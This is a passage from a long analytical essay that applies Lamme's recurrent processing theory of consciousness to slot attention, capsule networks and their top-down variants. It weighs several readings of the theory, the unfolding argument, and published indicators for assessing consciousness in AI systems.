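He has also suggested that a visual function may depend on consciousness simply because its signals must travel far in the brain, pass through many steps and take a long time. On that view, a long chain of lateral signals might serve as well as feedback from a higher area. His papers therefore count against the idea that short-range lateral interaction is sufficient for consciousness, but they leave open whether long-range lateral interaction is.

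### Physical loops and plastic synapses

An engineer could unroll a recurrent network, as van Bergen and Kriegeskorte describe, and build the result as a physical device with separate circuits for each time step. The device would produce the same outputs as the recurrent network, but no circuit would receive a signal that its own earlier activity had helped to cause. On the hardware reading, this device could not satisfy the theory, although one with physical loops could. That reading also creates a difficulty for recurrent programs on ordinary computers, because the computer's wiring does not reproduce the program's loops.

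Lamme's wish to define consciousness in neural terms supports this reading. He hopes that neural measurements could show, without relying on behaviour, whether consciousness is present in animals and in people who are in a coma or under anaesthesia. Such measurements detect physical events in tissue. However, Mudrik and colleagues list the theory as functionalist, and Lamme's 2020 paper is about visual functions.

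Critics of theories based on causal structure use this equivalence to make the "unfolding argument" that if a recurrent and a feedforward system behave identically, no behavioural experiment can show that only the recurrent one is conscious. Lamme has a partial answer, since he gives neural evidence the same weight as behaviour. He starts from clear cases, in which people report an obvious stimulus or deny seeing a deeply masked one, and uses the neural pattern found in them to judge disputed ones. This works reasonably well within one species. For machines there are no agreed clear cases, so his answer gives little help in choosing between the hardware reading and one that accepts algorithmic recurrence.

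The biology reading comes from Lamme's remarks on learning. According to the Hebb rule, a synapse changes when the neurons on both sides of it are active together. Lamme argues that recurrent processing creates this condition, and that a feedforward sweep passes without any lasting effect. He concludes that stimuli that evoke recurrence change the brain, and even writes that "we need consciousness to learn". He suggests studying NMDA receptors, molecules at the synapse that are involved in sustaining recurrent processing. He also cites a 2013 study which found that ketamine, which blocks these receptors, impairs the integration of visual features.

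Plasticity could be an ingredient of conscious processing or an effect of it. If it is an ingredient, a system whose connections cannot change in response to what it perceives would fail the requirement, however much feedback it had. If it is an effect, the system might still be conscious but lack a usual consequence of consciousness.

Lamme's wording in 2006 favours the second interpretation. He says that recurrent processes may share both phenomenal experience and a tendency to induce plasticity. From this he predicts that when people learn something about a stimulus that they cannot report, their learning should follow the colour they experience rather than the physical wavelength. In the 2018 paper he is willing to consider further ingredients, but this falls well short of making plasticity a condition.

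### Whether the lower level must be V1

Kozuch states the theory more precisely than Lamme does. In his working version, "lower-level visual content", such as colour, shape and motion, is conscious if and only if recurrent loops between V1 and a higher area represent it. He divides this into a Processing Claim, that recurrence is essential, and a Locational Claim, that the loops run between V1 and a higher area. Someone could reject the Locational Claim and keep the Processing Claim.

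The best-known evidence for V1's role is an experiment by Pascual-Leone and Walsh (2001). A magnetic pulse over the motion area V5 usually makes people see a moving phosphene, a small streak of light. When a second pulse suppressed V1 about 25 milliseconds later, people did not see the phosphene. Kozuch attributes this to the second pulse interrupting a loop that was forming between V5 and V1.

In several other experiments, pulses over the back of the brain prevented people from seeing an ordinary stimulus. In one, the pulses worked when they came 80 to 100 milliseconds after the stimulus. Ro and colleagues (2003) applied pulses over early visual areas 100 to 140 milliseconds after a mask. The pulses stopped the mask from hiding the first stimulus, presumably because they interrupted the mask's recurrent processing.

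Some critics think the pulses in these experiments may have come early enough to disrupt the feedforward signal. Others explain masking by lateral inhibition, without any feedback loop. Kozuch mentions both objections and sets them aside. The timing objection is less persuasive against the phosphene experiment, because the activity there began in V5 and no visual signal was traveling up from the eyes.

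Studies of blindness also suggest that V1 matters for visual experience. People blinded by V1 damage typically stop having visual experiences, while people blinded by other causes can still have phosphenes or hallucinations.

Dominic ffytche and Semir Zeki disagree in *The primary visual cortex, and feedback to it, are not necessary for conscious vision* (2011). They tested three patients who were blind in half of their visual field. Brain scans confirmed damage to V1 in two, and the researchers inferred it in the third. All three patients reported some awareness of moving stimuli in the blind half. The experience was degraded, but ffytche and Zeki judged it clearly visual.

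One convincing case would refute the claim that V1 is always necessary. A defender of the claim can reply that some V1 tissue may have survived, or that the patients may have been reporting a feeling that something had moved rather than a visual experience of it. Neither reply is obviously right, and both become less plausible as more such patients are found.

Kozuch accepts that, in rare circumstances, some patients seem to have conscious vision without V1. He argues that local recurrency theory needs at most minor amendments to fit the evidence against it. He is defending the broader view that activity in visual areas can be sufficient for conscious vision, so he doesn't mind whether the amended theory still counts as local recurrency theory.

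Two of his amendments affect what "lower" means. He restricts the theory to lower-level content because it is unclear which loop would underlie the experience of recognising something as, say, a dog. The inferotemporal cortex recognises objects but has no direct connection with V1. It seems more natural for it to exchange signals with mid-level areas, which supply the shape, colour and motion that recognition depends on.

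His other amendment concerns V2, the area just above V1. V2 has richer connections to the higher areas than V1 does, and magnetic pulses that suppress it 44 to 104 milliseconds after a stimulus can also prevent the stimulus from being seen. Kozuch thinks it unlikely that V2 could take the place of V1, given the evidence that many visual experiences need V1. It is more plausible that the loop has to include both.

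Lamme's position on V1 is less strict than Kozuch's working version. In a 2006 paper, Lamme wrote that blindsight might show that the basis of visual experience is the ventral stream (the route through the cortex that serves object recognition), V1 itself, or the interaction between V1 and higher areas. Later in the paper, he draws on Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to the integration of information in a system. He takes from it the idea that recurrent interaction is the crucial feature and that the regions sustaining it affect only the type of experience.

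If that is right, V1's role is a fact about human vision, not a requirement for conscious systems in general. The patients described by ffytche and Zeki would be evidence against the Locational Claim but not against the exchange reading, provided that their remaining visual areas exchanged signals. Those areas may have done so, since V5 still receives some visual information through subcortical routes after V1 damage, but we cannot tell from the patients' reports of awareness.

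A system without a V1 still needs some stage that counts as lower. Kozuch's account of object recognition suggests that which stage this is may depend on the content of the experience. Experiencing an edge's exact position might require feedback to the stage that represents edges, while experiencing something *as a bicycle* might require only an exchange with the stage that represents wheels and frames.

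### How assessments of AI translate the theory

Applying the theory to software requires turning it into properties that an assessor can look for. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues did this for several theories in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They gave recurrent processing theory two indicators: the modules that process the system's input use algorithmic recurrence, and those modules generate organised, integrated perceptual representations. A later journal paper (2025) uses the same two indicators.

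These indicators correspond closely to the repetition and organisation readings. The researchers adopt computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness, as a working assumption, which sets aside the hardware and biology readings before the assessment starts. The indicators also leave out the direction of the recurrence, since neither requires a signal from a higher level to a lower one.

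It is also lenient because the indicators are separate, so a system could have both even if its recurrence did nothing to organise the scene. Lamme's central point is that recurrence and the organisation of the scene are connected.

Shiller and colleagues handle the ambiguity by including more than one version of the theory in their Digital Consciousness Model. The model contains 13 stances, which include both scientific theories and less formal views about what is conscious. A pure version of recurrent processing theory concerns recurrence as such, while a perceptual version ties recurrence to perception. Users can view the result for each stance separately or combine the stances, weighted by how plausible a small group of experts found them.

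Each stance depends on some of 20 general features, including recurrent processing. About 70 subfeatures connect these features to 206 indicators, which are properties that are easier to observe. Experts estimate how likely it is that a system has each indicator, and the model uses these estimates to raise or lower the probability that the system is conscious. No indicator is necessary or sufficient on any stance.

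This approach preserves a disagreement that Butlin and colleagues' list reduces to two items, and it suits a theory whose conditions are unsettled. But it turns a strict requirement into a matter of degree. If feedback to an early level is necessary, a system without it should fail however many other indicators it has. A model that treats every indicator as partial evidence cannot produce that result. Shiller and colleagues deliberately describe stances in terms of broad commitments, and they warn that every theory can be satisfied in fairly trivial ways.

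The September 2026 framework by Chandaria and colleagues comes closest to the exchange reading, because it requires top-down connections through which a system acts on its own processing layers. A loop that only repeats an operation on its latest output would not obviously qualify. The framework is less specific about what the exchange has to accomplish, and it omits the perceptual organisation that Lamme emphasised in 2020.

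The same framework can place the hardware and biology readings without ruling them out in advance. It distinguishes five levels for describing a system: its behaviour, its computations, its intrinsic causal structure, its organisation as an organism, and its relation to its environment. The repetition, organisation and exchange readings can all be stated at the level of computation. The hardware reading fits better at the level of causal structure, where two systems that compute the same function may still differ. Chandaria and colleagues treat a demand for a particular material, such as living tissue, as a constraint that can apply across several levels.

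Their wording also does not specify how far down the top-down influence must reach. A connection from a network's last layer acts on the system's own processing layers whether it goes to the layer just beneath or to the first layer.

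## Whether slot and capsule models meet the requirement

Neither slot attention nor capsule routing has a connection, short or long, that changes an earlier layer. They therefore fail the requirement on the exchange reading of Lamme's theory, but not necessarily on all five readings.

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to a published verdict. Its examples of vision systems that organise a scene include MONet, a network that picks out objects one after another and reconstructs each. It does not discuss slot attention or capsule networks there, so the verdicts below are inferences from the algorithms and from Lamme's wording.

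| Reading | Slot attention | Sequential capsule routing (dynamic and EM) | Concurrent capsule routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Yes. The same update runs on the slots in every round. | Yes. Each round revises the higher capsules and the coefficients. | Yes. All layers above the primary capsules update in every round. |
| Organisation | Probably. The loop divides the image among slots, though the evidence concerns objects more than background. | Partly. The loop assigns parts to wholes but does not mark out a figure's surface. | Partly, for the same reason. |
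| Exchange | No. No encoder activity depends on a slot. | No. Each layer is final before the layer above it starts. | No. Influence spreads upwards and sideways, never down. |
| Hardware | No on ordinary chips. A chip with physical loops could change this. | The same. | The same. |
| Biology | No. The weights stay constant while the model processes an image. | No. The coefficients change, but nothing lasts beyond the image. | No, for the same reason. |

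The organisation row is the hardest to fill in, because Lamme means both grouping and the separation of figure from ground. Locatello and colleagues left the background out of their scores, so the 98.8 per cent on CLEVR6 shows that slot attention separates the solids from one another, but not that it separates them from the background. When they replaced the slot module with a plain feedforward network, the score fell to 60.4 per cent on CLEVR6 and to 25.1 per cent on Tetrominoes, a set of simple block shapes on which slot attention scored 99.5. The slot module is therefore responsible for much of the organisation. But the replacement removes both the competition between slots and the repetition, so the comparison can't show how much the repetition contributes.

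Butlin and colleagues also require a coherent scene, with objects in spatial relations. A slot can record where its object is, but no step in the original model relates one object's position to another's, and a set of separate descriptions may not form an integrated scene. Still, MONet scored slightly below slot attention, with 96.2 per cent on CLEVR6 and 90.4 per cent on Multi-dSprites, the two image sets that Locatello and colleagues used to compare them. If MONet is evidence that machines can organise a scene, then slot attention is too.

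For the hardware row, Butlin and colleagues distinguish algorithmic recurrence from implementational recurrence, in which individual physical neurons process information repeatedly because of feedback loops. Ordinary computers have only algorithmic recurrence. Chandaria and colleagues say that a standard chip moves data between memory and processor on a fixed schedule, so the parts that carry out one step do not feed back to the parts that carry out another. A neuromorphic chip, which has separate physical components for its artificial neurons, could give the slot update a physical loop, but that loop would still run from slots to slots.

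### Weighting a feature and changing its gain

Neuroscientists often describe attention as a change in a neuron's gain, a factor that multiplies its response to every stimulus. Slot attention multiplies too. Because the map V that turns features into values is linear,

aₙₖ (V xₙ) = V (aₙₖ xₙ)

The left side shows what the algorithm does: it computes a value and then weights it by the slot's share. The right side shows what would happen if the slot had first changed the feature's gain. Slot k receives the same vector either way, so a defender can say that slots do modulate features, and that where the multiplication is written is only a matter of notation.

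The equation is correct, but it covers only one slot at a time. In the worked example of slot attention, the feature (2, 0) is multiplied by 0.599 for slot 1 and by 0.401 for slot 2 in the same round. A neuron has one firing rate at any moment and sends spikes at that rate to every cell it contacts, so no single gain could produce both factors.

A real change of gain would also affect the next round. If slot 1's factor applied to the feature itself, (2, 0) would shrink to about (1.20, 0). Its key would shrink too, and slot 1's share of the feature in the second round would be 0.578. The actual share is 0.629, because the algorithm computes the key from the original feature every round.

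Using a single slot would avoid conflicting factors, but it does not help the defender, because a softmax with one term always gives a share of exactly one. Slot attention therefore weights features only when several slots compete for them, and in that case weighting a feature is not the same as changing its gain. The same is true of routing coefficients, which sum to one over the higher capsules.

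The same standard applies to brains. Suppose that feedback acted only on the endings of a V1 neuron's fibres in one higher area and didn't change the neuron's firing. That area would receive a different signal, but any other area receiving input from the neuron would get the same signal as before. This would not be feature-changing feedback either. The recordings from monkeys, however, show that the firing of V1 itself changes.

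### Where the cortex would begin

One could also argue that it doesn't matter that the features are fixed. Visual signals pass through the retina and the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, before they reach V1. If the encoder corresponds to those two stages, the slot loop begins where the cortex begins, and requiring slots to change encoder features is like requiring the cortex to change the retina.

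Whether the comparison works depends on what encoder features represent. Cells in the retina and the visual part of the thalamus respond mainly to small spots that are lighter or darker than their surroundings. The first layer of a trained convolutional network typically contains filters for edges at particular angles, which already resembles V1, and later layers go much further. Chatzisavvas and colleagues found that DINO's features capture what kind of object is at a location, which no cell in the retina does. Such an encoder does much of what the visual cortex does, including some of what its upper areas do. The objection is more plausible for the original model's small encoder, which was trained from scratch on scenes of simple solids.

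Treating the encoder as the thalamus and the slots or capsules as the whole cortex still doesn't give these models an exchange between high and low cortical areas. In a slot model, that exchange would have to take place among the slots, which are all at one level. Concurrent routing has several levels above its primary capsules, but a change in one of them never affects a level below. The thalamus is also less isolated than an encoder, since it receives many fibres from V1.

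Locatello and colleagues use "encoder" for the convolutional network and slot attention together, since the two jointly turn an image into slots. This can mislead, because part of the encoder in this sense does change from round to round. However, only the slots change, while the feature map stays fixed.

### Competition as a lateral connection

Slots affect one another in every round. In the worked example, slot 1 moves from (0.6, 0.4) to (1.132, 0.868) in the first round. If slot 2 starts at (0, 1) instead of (0.4, 0.6), slot 1 moves to (1.358, 0.642), because slot 2 now takes less of the first feature and more of the third. Slots are units at the same stage of processing, and Lamme counts lateral connections between such units as a form of recurrence, so perhaps slot attention meets his theory's requirement.

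Slot attention has lateral recurrence, and so do the higher capsules, which compete for each lower capsule's output. How much this matters depends on where the lateral influence acts. Lateral connections within V1 change the responses of neurons that represent edges, whereas competition between slots changes object vectors and leaves the description of the edges unchanged. On the exchange reading, competition between slots doesn't meet the requirement, because it sends no signal from a higher level to a lower one.

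Slot attention would meet the requirement if lateral recurrence anywhere in a visual system were enough, but that is a looser theory than Lamme's papers support. The papers count against short-range lateral interaction being sufficient and leave open whether long-range interaction is. It is unclear which of the two the competition between slots resembles, because slots have no positions in a sheet of tissue and every slot competes with every other at every location in the image.

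The competition does more for the organisation reading, since it is what divides the image among the slots.

### Context inside a transformer encoder

Most current slot models use a vision transformer as their encoder. In each layer, self-attention updates every image patch with a weighted mixture of information from all the others. A patch of slanted lines can therefore get a different vector inside a figure than in the background, before the model forms any slots. If feedback matters because it supplies context, the encoder seems to have that context already, without a second pass.

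This is probably right about the context, and the last layer of such an encoder would probably show some figure-ground modulation if someone measured it. But in Lamme's recordings, the same neurons responded alike to figure and background at first and differently a little later. In a transformer, the vectors for a figure patch and a background patch start out alike in the input layer and differ in later layers. The input-layer vector never changes to reflect whether its patch belongs to a figure.

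Chandaria and colleagues make a similar point about language models, describing self-attention as a very wide feedforward computation in which parts interact in pairs but do not constrain one another. However, they also report that, within a single pass, language models keep a small set of representations that many later layers read. This is much like a global workspace, with network depth taking the place of time.

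If depth can substitute for time in a workspace, it might also do so in recurrence. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte cite a proof that residual networks, whose layers add their output to their input, are equivalent to recurrent networks when certain layers share weights. Vision transformers also add each layer's output to its input. Many of them, including DINO, carry an extra vector that belongs to no patch. This vector gathers information from the whole image in one layer, and the patches can take information from it in the next. If successive layers counted as one stage at successive moments, a summary of the whole image would change local features, which is close to what the exchange reading requires.

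In an ordinary vision transformer, each layer has its own weights, so no layer is a later copy of an earlier one and the comparison fails. The comparison would be much harder to dismiss for a transformer that applied a single layer repeatedly, and such an encoder might meet the requirement on its own. Slot attention would not help it do so, because the exchange would be over before the first slot was updated.

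### Unrolling the three rounds

Three rounds of slot attention can run as three consecutive layers with identical weights. This version produces the same outputs and has no backward connections, so one might doubt that the model has a loop. According to Butlin and colleagues, AI systems generally run recurrent networks as layers in this way.

Unrolling slot attention takes little computation, since slot attention accounts for less than one per cent of DINOSAUR's total. A brain could not unroll in this way, because the skull has no room for a new copy of V1 at every step. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte therefore separate recurrent networks that remain practical when unrolled from those that grow too large to build or run.

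One-way refinement and feedback that changes early visual features still differ after unrolling. Unrolled slot attention has one copy of the encoder followed by three copies of the slot module. If the slots fed back into the encoder, the unrolled network would need several copies of the encoder. The dependency test gives the same result before and after unrolling.

### The unfolding argument

A more radical argument replaces a system with one that preserves only its inputs and outputs. *The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) starts from a theorem that a feedforward network with enough units can approximate any input-output function as closely as one likes. Recurrent networks can do the same. A feedforward network can therefore replace a recurrent one, and nothing inside the replacement has to correspond to the original's steps.

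Their targets are causal structure theories, which tie consciousness to the way a system's parts interact, whatever the system does. They name two, Lamme's theory and integrated information theory. The argument has four premises:

1. Science relies on physical measurements, which in this field depend on people's reports of their experience.
2. For every recurrent system there is a feedforward system with the same input-output function, and the reverse.
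3. No experiment can tell two such systems apart unless it measures brain activity or other internal workings.
4. Brain activity cannot serve as an indicator of consciousness from the outset, because its relation to consciousness is what researchers want to discover.

A causal structure theorist must then either accept that the feedforward twin may be conscious, which makes the theory false, or insist that it is not, which no experiment could support and which therefore puts the theory outside science. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) attributes this problem to the fact that the physical process supposed to generate consciousness need not accompany any particular behaviour.

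*Hard Criteria for Empirical Theories of Consciousness* (Doerig, Schurger and Herzog, 2020) applies this to vision with a thought experiment. Surgeons replace a patient's early visual cortex with a feedforward implant that produces the same outputs from the same inputs. The rest of the brain receives the same signals as before, so the patient describes the world in the same way. If visual experience required recurrence in the replaced tissue, that experience is gone, but nothing the patient says or does could reveal the loss. By the same reasoning, the figure-ground recordings cannot support Lamme's theory, because a feedforward network could produce all the same reports.

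Doerig and colleagues do not deny that recurrence may be a good marker of consciousness in people. They think this is because a recurrent brain gets more done with fewer neurons. They also exempt theories that define consciousness by a function. For example, they sketch a feedforward version of a global workspace, in which each layer copies its contents to the next and other networks can read any layer.

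Lamme's theory may qualify for the same exemption. He told Butlin and colleagues that it can be read as requiring only algorithmic recurrence, and on that reading an unrolled twin meets the requirement just as the original does. This helps only with twins that go through the same steps. A table listing the right output for every possible input would behave the same way without recurrence of any kind. It wouldn't broadcast anything either, so global workspace theory faces the same difficulty. If the premises are sound, they threaten nearly every theory on which consciousness depends on what happens between input and output.

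That is a good reason to suspect the premise about brain activity. Lamme already rejects that premise, since his method uses neural evidence alongside behaviour. Tsuchiya, Andrillon and Haun (2020) also defend causal structure theories in *A reply to "the unfolding argument"*. According to the summary in SelfAwarePatterns' *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), they think the argument assumes a behaviourist and functionalist outlook. Two systems with the same function may be indistinguishable in every respect except consciousness. They think it is fair to use what we know about the inside of a human when comparing a human with a black box.

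Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, answer that if consciousness can differ while everything measurable stays the same, it has no effect on what people report, so their reports are no guide to it. Yet integrated information theory takes its axioms from such reports. The answer also has some force against Lamme, because his clear cases begin with what people say they saw. He can reply that in an actual brain, recurrence helps cause the report, even if a very different machine could produce the same words without it.

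Other critics dispute that every recurrent network has an equivalent feedforward network. According to the abstract of a talk listed by World Wide, the equivalence may hold only for static input-output functions, not for patterns that unfold in time. *A Caveat Regarding the Unfolding Argument* offers proofs that the equivalence does not hold for recurrent networks whose connection weights change rapidly as they run.

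Neither point applies to slot attention, which usually works on a single still image for a fixed number of rounds with constant weights. Unrolling it therefore gives an exactly equivalent feedforward network. Capsule routing can also be unrolled, although its coefficients behave somewhat like connection strengths that change quickly. Every image starts from the same scores, and a fixed rule updates them for a set number of rounds, so each coefficient can be treated as one more activity that multiplies another.

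If the unfolding argument succeeds anyway, the structural version of Lamme's theory is false or untestable, and it matters much less whether anything satisfies it. The argument gives no reason to think that slots affect the encoder.

### How small a conscious loop could be

If a recurrent loop is sufficient for consciousness, and not only necessary, far too many things seem to qualify. *Hard Criteria*, by Doerig and colleagues, makes the small-network argument against several theories, using networks of fewer than ten neurons. These theories include global workspace theory, so the problem isn't limited to recurrence.

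The worked example of slot attention shows how easily a small system can satisfy the various readings. Its three features and two slots have two numbers each, which makes ten numbers, apart from the shares computed from them. It repeats an operation on its own output, so it satisfies the repetition reading. Its loop also sorts the features into two groups, which is a minimal form of perceptual organisation. The organisation reading may exclude a pair of neurons, but it includes systems that are not much bigger. Adding a tenth of the weighted average of the slots back to each feature would satisfy the exchange reading as well, still with ten numbers, but hardly anyone would call the resulting system conscious.

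One response is to require more than recurrence. Doerig and colleagues doubt that size is enough, because a million neurons that all do the same thing behave like a single neuron. Complexity has a similar problem, since by many definitions a network of fewer than ten neurons can be highly complex. A special ingredient might work, but it could explain more about consciousness than recurrence does.

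The alternative is to accept that small networks are conscious. Researchers would then need a rule for deciding which ones are, but they have no clear cases to test it on because small networks produce no reports of experience. They would also need to explain why a person seems to have a single experience when the human brain may contain billions of small recurrent circuits.

Lamme considers both responses. Chandaria and colleagues point out that the difficulty also arises in the brain, where recurrent processing occurs in many circuits that nobody associates with consciousness. The theory does not yet specify what distinguishes the recurrence that produces experience from the rest.

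If any loop is enough for consciousness, then slot attention and the ten-number example are both conscious. If consciousness also requires the missing ingredient, nobody can check whether slot attention has it until someone identifies that ingredient.

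## Top-down signals that stop short of the encoder

Several research groups have added what they call a top-down pathway to slot attention, usually citing human vision as the inspiration. The original algorithm lacks an exchange between levels. Whether these pathways supply one depends on which quantities they change, and whether they do so while the network is still processing the image.

### A second pass with rescaled values

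Kim and colleagues designed self-modulating slot attention for objects whose parts look different from one another. Slot attention groups similar features, which works for a plain red cube but less well for a person, whose hair, face and coat have little in common. With a rough initial estimate that the image contains a person, the model could favour the features that matter for people.

Their model is DINOSAUR with a second pass through slot attention:

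1. The encoder computes the features xₙ once.
2. Ordinary slot attention runs for three rounds and produces slots sₖ and shares aₙₖ.
3. The model matches each slot to the nearest vector in a codebook, a list of vectors that it learned during training. For everyday photographs the codebook has 512 codes. The training images had no labels, but particular codes came to stand for pizzas, zebras or motorcycles.
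4. A small network turns the slot's code into a channel gain gₖ, with one multiplier for each entry of a value vector.
5. The shares from the first pass give a spatial gain, with one multiplier for each location: hₙₖ = 1 + (aₙₖ − āₖ). Here āₖ is the slot's average share, so the gain exceeds one wherever the slot had more than its average.
6. Slot attention runs for three more rounds from the same starting slots and with the same weights, but each slot now collects rescaled values:

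uₖ = Σₙ wₙₖ (hₙₖ gₖ ⊙ valueₙ)

The symbol ⊙ means entrywise multiplication. The keys are unchanged, so the model still matches slots to locations using the original features. No step after the first writes to xₙ, and the derivative of the encoder's activity with respect to the slots is still zero.

In the earlier worked example, slot 1 ended its third round with shares of 0.665, 0.5 and 0.335, which give spatial gains of 1.165, 1 and 0.835. Suppose its code gives a channel gain of (1.2, 0.8) and slot 2's code gives (0.8, 1.2). The feature (2, 0) then counts as (2.80, 0) for slot 1 and as (1.34, 0) for slot 2. In the first round of the second pass, slot 1 moves from (0.6, 0.4) to (1.516, 0.624), whereas the ordinary algorithm would move it to (1.132, 0.868). Its share of that feature in the next round is 0.856 instead of 0.629. The slots divide the image much more sharply, but the features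 are still (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2). Because the gains differ from slot to slot, no single change to a feature could replace them, and the same is true of ordinary shares.

The gains also can't separate two bicycles if the encoder gives them identical features. Each slot's share is the same for both bicycles, so the spatial gains are equal, and the channel gain doesn't vary with location.

### Modulation compared with repetition

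Kim and colleagues tested their model on COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs. The table gives foreground ARI and mean best overlap.

| Version | Foreground ARI | Mean best overlap |
|---|---|---|
| DINOSAUR, three rounds | 34.8 | 30.5 |
| DINOSAUR, six rounds | 28.5 | 28.2 |
| Self-modulating slot attention | 37.3 | 32.7 |
| Without the codebook | 36.3 | 32.3 |
| Without the channel gain | 35.1 | 32.5 |
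| Without the spatial gain | 36.0 | 31.9 |
| With raw shares as the spatial gain | 35.2 | 31.7 |

The self-modulating model runs six rounds in all, but the additional rounds alone can't explain its advantage, since they made ordinary DINOSAUR worse.

But 34.8 is a fairer baseline than 28.5 for measuring what the gains contribute. The second pass starts again from the original slots, so no slot goes through six consecutive rounds. If every gain were one, the second pass would repeat the first and give the three-round result. Measured against 34.8, the gains add about 2.5 points for less than 1 per cent more computation. Even this comparison is inexact, because each version learned its own weights.

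Ablations that removed one component at a time suggest that both gains help, but they don't show which matters more, because removing the channel gain lowers foreground ARI the most and mean best overlap the least. Using raw shares as the spatial gain works worse than having no spatial gain, probably because shares are below one and so shrink every value.

The benefit also depends heavily on the size of the codebook, which makes it fragile. It appeared with 512 codes, but with 128, 256 or 1,024, foreground ARI fell to between 31.4 and 33.1, below ordinary DINOSAUR. Kim and colleagues did not need test scores to choose 512, because their rule uses only training images. They keep doubling the codebook until the variety of codes in use stops growing.

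### The same kind of gain on radar images

*Learning Object-Centric Representations in SAR Images with Multi-Level Feature Fusion* (Jang, Cho and Kim, 2025) adapts the method to radar images. Its model, SlotSAR, uses two slots to separate a vehicle from its surroundings. SlotSAR's gain also multiplies the values inside the slot module and leaves the encoder's output unchanged, but the spatial half of the gain is updated in every round instead of after a complete first pass. The other half depends only on the image, because it replaces the learned code with a second set of image features that capture how surfaces scatter the radar signal.

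On scenes with unfamiliar backgrounds, DINOSAUR had an ARI of 16.2 per cent. This rose to 29.3 with the spatial gain alone, 31.2 with the scattering features alone, and 33.4 with both. The scattering features, which use no top-down signal, were therefore enough to produce most of the improvement.

Learned codes failed badly on these images, scoring 0.28 per cent when combined with the spatial gain. Jang and colleagues explain that vehicles and background clutter look so similar on radar that both slots match the same code, get the same channel gain and settle on the same regions. The figure needs some caution, because self-modulating slot attention and one version of DINOSAUR have identical scores in every test setting in the paper's main results. The two methods may have failed in the same way, or the table may contain an error. But the explanation is plausible, since a gain computed from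 the slots will carry any confusion between them into the next pass.

### Features adapted during training

The method in *ContextFusion and Bootstrap* does change the encoder's features, and slots help to determine how. A small layer after the encoder rescales and shifts each feature:

x̂ₙ = α xₙ + β

The model applies this gain to the features themselves, before slot attention starts. The dependency test concerns when the slots influence α and β.

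During training, two branches process each image. One has extra information about foreground and background, and its object masks are the target. The other receives the adapted features but has a deliberately weaker slot module, which starts from scratch and slowly takes on the weights of the better one. Training adjusts α and β to bring the two branches' masks closer, and this adjustment leaves the weaker slot module unchanged. Because its slots are coarse, the second branch can match the target only if its features improve.

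At test time, the model combines the trained layer with the better slot module, and α and β are now the same for every image. The slots formed for a photograph of a bicycle don't affect that photograph's features, so the model fails the dependency test. Slots influence features only through training, like the gradients that adjust an encoder's weights.

*Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition* (2025) treats learning signals in a similar way. The Common Model is a general outline of how a human-like mind is organised. One of its modules processes information forward but has backward signals for learning. The paper concludes that recurrent processing theory would not predict experience in that module, because the learning signals are distinct from performance.

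The adapted features bring a fairly small improvement. On COCO, the information about foreground and background raised DINOSAUR's mean best overlap from 31.1 to 31.7, and the adapted features raised it to 32.2.

TDGNet, described in *Top-Down Guidance for Learning Object-Centric Representations* (Zou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), is harder to classify. In each training step, the model reconstructs the image from its slots and runs the encoder again on the reconstruction. It then adjusts the encoder so that the features at each location predict the slot that covers it. The encoder's second response depends on the slots, so the training step arguably passes the dependency test. But the encoder is responding to a different image, and its response is used only to compute the training error, not fed back to the slots.

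After training, TDGNet encodes each new image once. It then finds features whose predicted slot is far from every existing slot, which suggests a missed object, and adds slots for them. It also merges slots that are too similar. *Top-Down Guidance for Learning Object-Centric Representations* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes this stage as bringing low-level details to the higher representations, so the information travels up. On MOVi-C, a set of computer-generated scenes with realistic objects, the training method raised foreground ARI from 58.6 to 61.2. Correcting the slots then raised it to 68.5 without changing the features.

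### Learning from a single scene

Some models continue to learn after training, which blurs the distinction between learning and processing an image. *Test-time Adaptation with Slot-Centric Models* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) introduces Slot-TTA, which adapts its weights separately to each test scene. It reconstructs the scene from its slots and changes its weights to reduce the reconstruction error, repeating this 150 times.

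The researchers tested a version that adapts all its weights, including the encoder's. After each step, the encoder responds slightly differently to the same scene, and the difference depends partly on what the slots contained, so this version passes the dependency test. However, adaptation takes about 10 seconds per scene on their hardware, compared with 0.1 seconds for one ordinary pass.

The model was trained on scenes with five to seven objects and tested on scenes with 16 to 30. Without adaptation, its ARI was 0.70 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Adapting only the slot parameters raised this to 0.76, and adapting all the weights raised it to 0.82. Changing the encoder may account for part of the difference, but adapting all the weights also changed the decoder. On scenes with five to seven objects, adapting all the weights gave no improvement.

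### What the changes alter under each reading

Ordinary slot attention already satisfies the repetition reading, so adding a top-down signal doesn't change the result. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) lists the same two indicators for recurrent processing theory as Butlin and colleagues. It lists top-down perception as an indicator for computational higher-order theories, which concern a system's monitoring of its own perceptions. A top-down pathway might therefore count in a model's favour under those theories.

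The organisation reading gains the most support, because self-modulation is evidence that signals derived from the slots improve how the next pass divides the image. Shiller and colleagues say the perceptual version of the theory involves feedback loops that resolve ambiguity and highlight salient features, which fairly describes the two gains. The foreground information in *ContextFusion and Bootstrap* addresses another weakness, which is that the original evidence for slot attention left out the background. The separation is still rough, with only 48.4 per cent overlap with the labelled regions on COCO.

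On the exchange reading, the case for self-modulating slot attention is stronger than the case for the original. The values come earlier in processing than the slots, and in the second pass the slots rescale them. This rescaling might satisfy the loosest published formulation, which requires only that information pass from later stages to earlier ones. Chandaria and colleagues require the "appropriate type" of top-down feedback, and whether the rescaling qualifies is debatable.

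The values are only one linear step away from the encoder's output, and each slot has its own rescaled copy of them, but the encoder's features do not change. Lamme describes a change in the lower level itself, such as V1, which neither self-modulating slot attention nor SlotSAR produces. *ContextFusion and Bootstrap* does change the encoder's features, but not in response to the slots for the current image.

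None of these models changes the conclusion about the hardware reading, because a gain is one more step in a program. Self-modulation doesn't affect the biology reading either, because the model's weights stay fixed while the gains change.

Slot-TTA fits both the exchange and biology readings better. When it adapts all its weights, its later stages change how the encoder responds to the current scene, and its connections change in response to what it processes. But the change in connections comes first and produces the change in activity, whereas in Lamme's account the exchange of signals comes first and makes lasting changes in synapses possible.

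## Networks whose later stages change their early features

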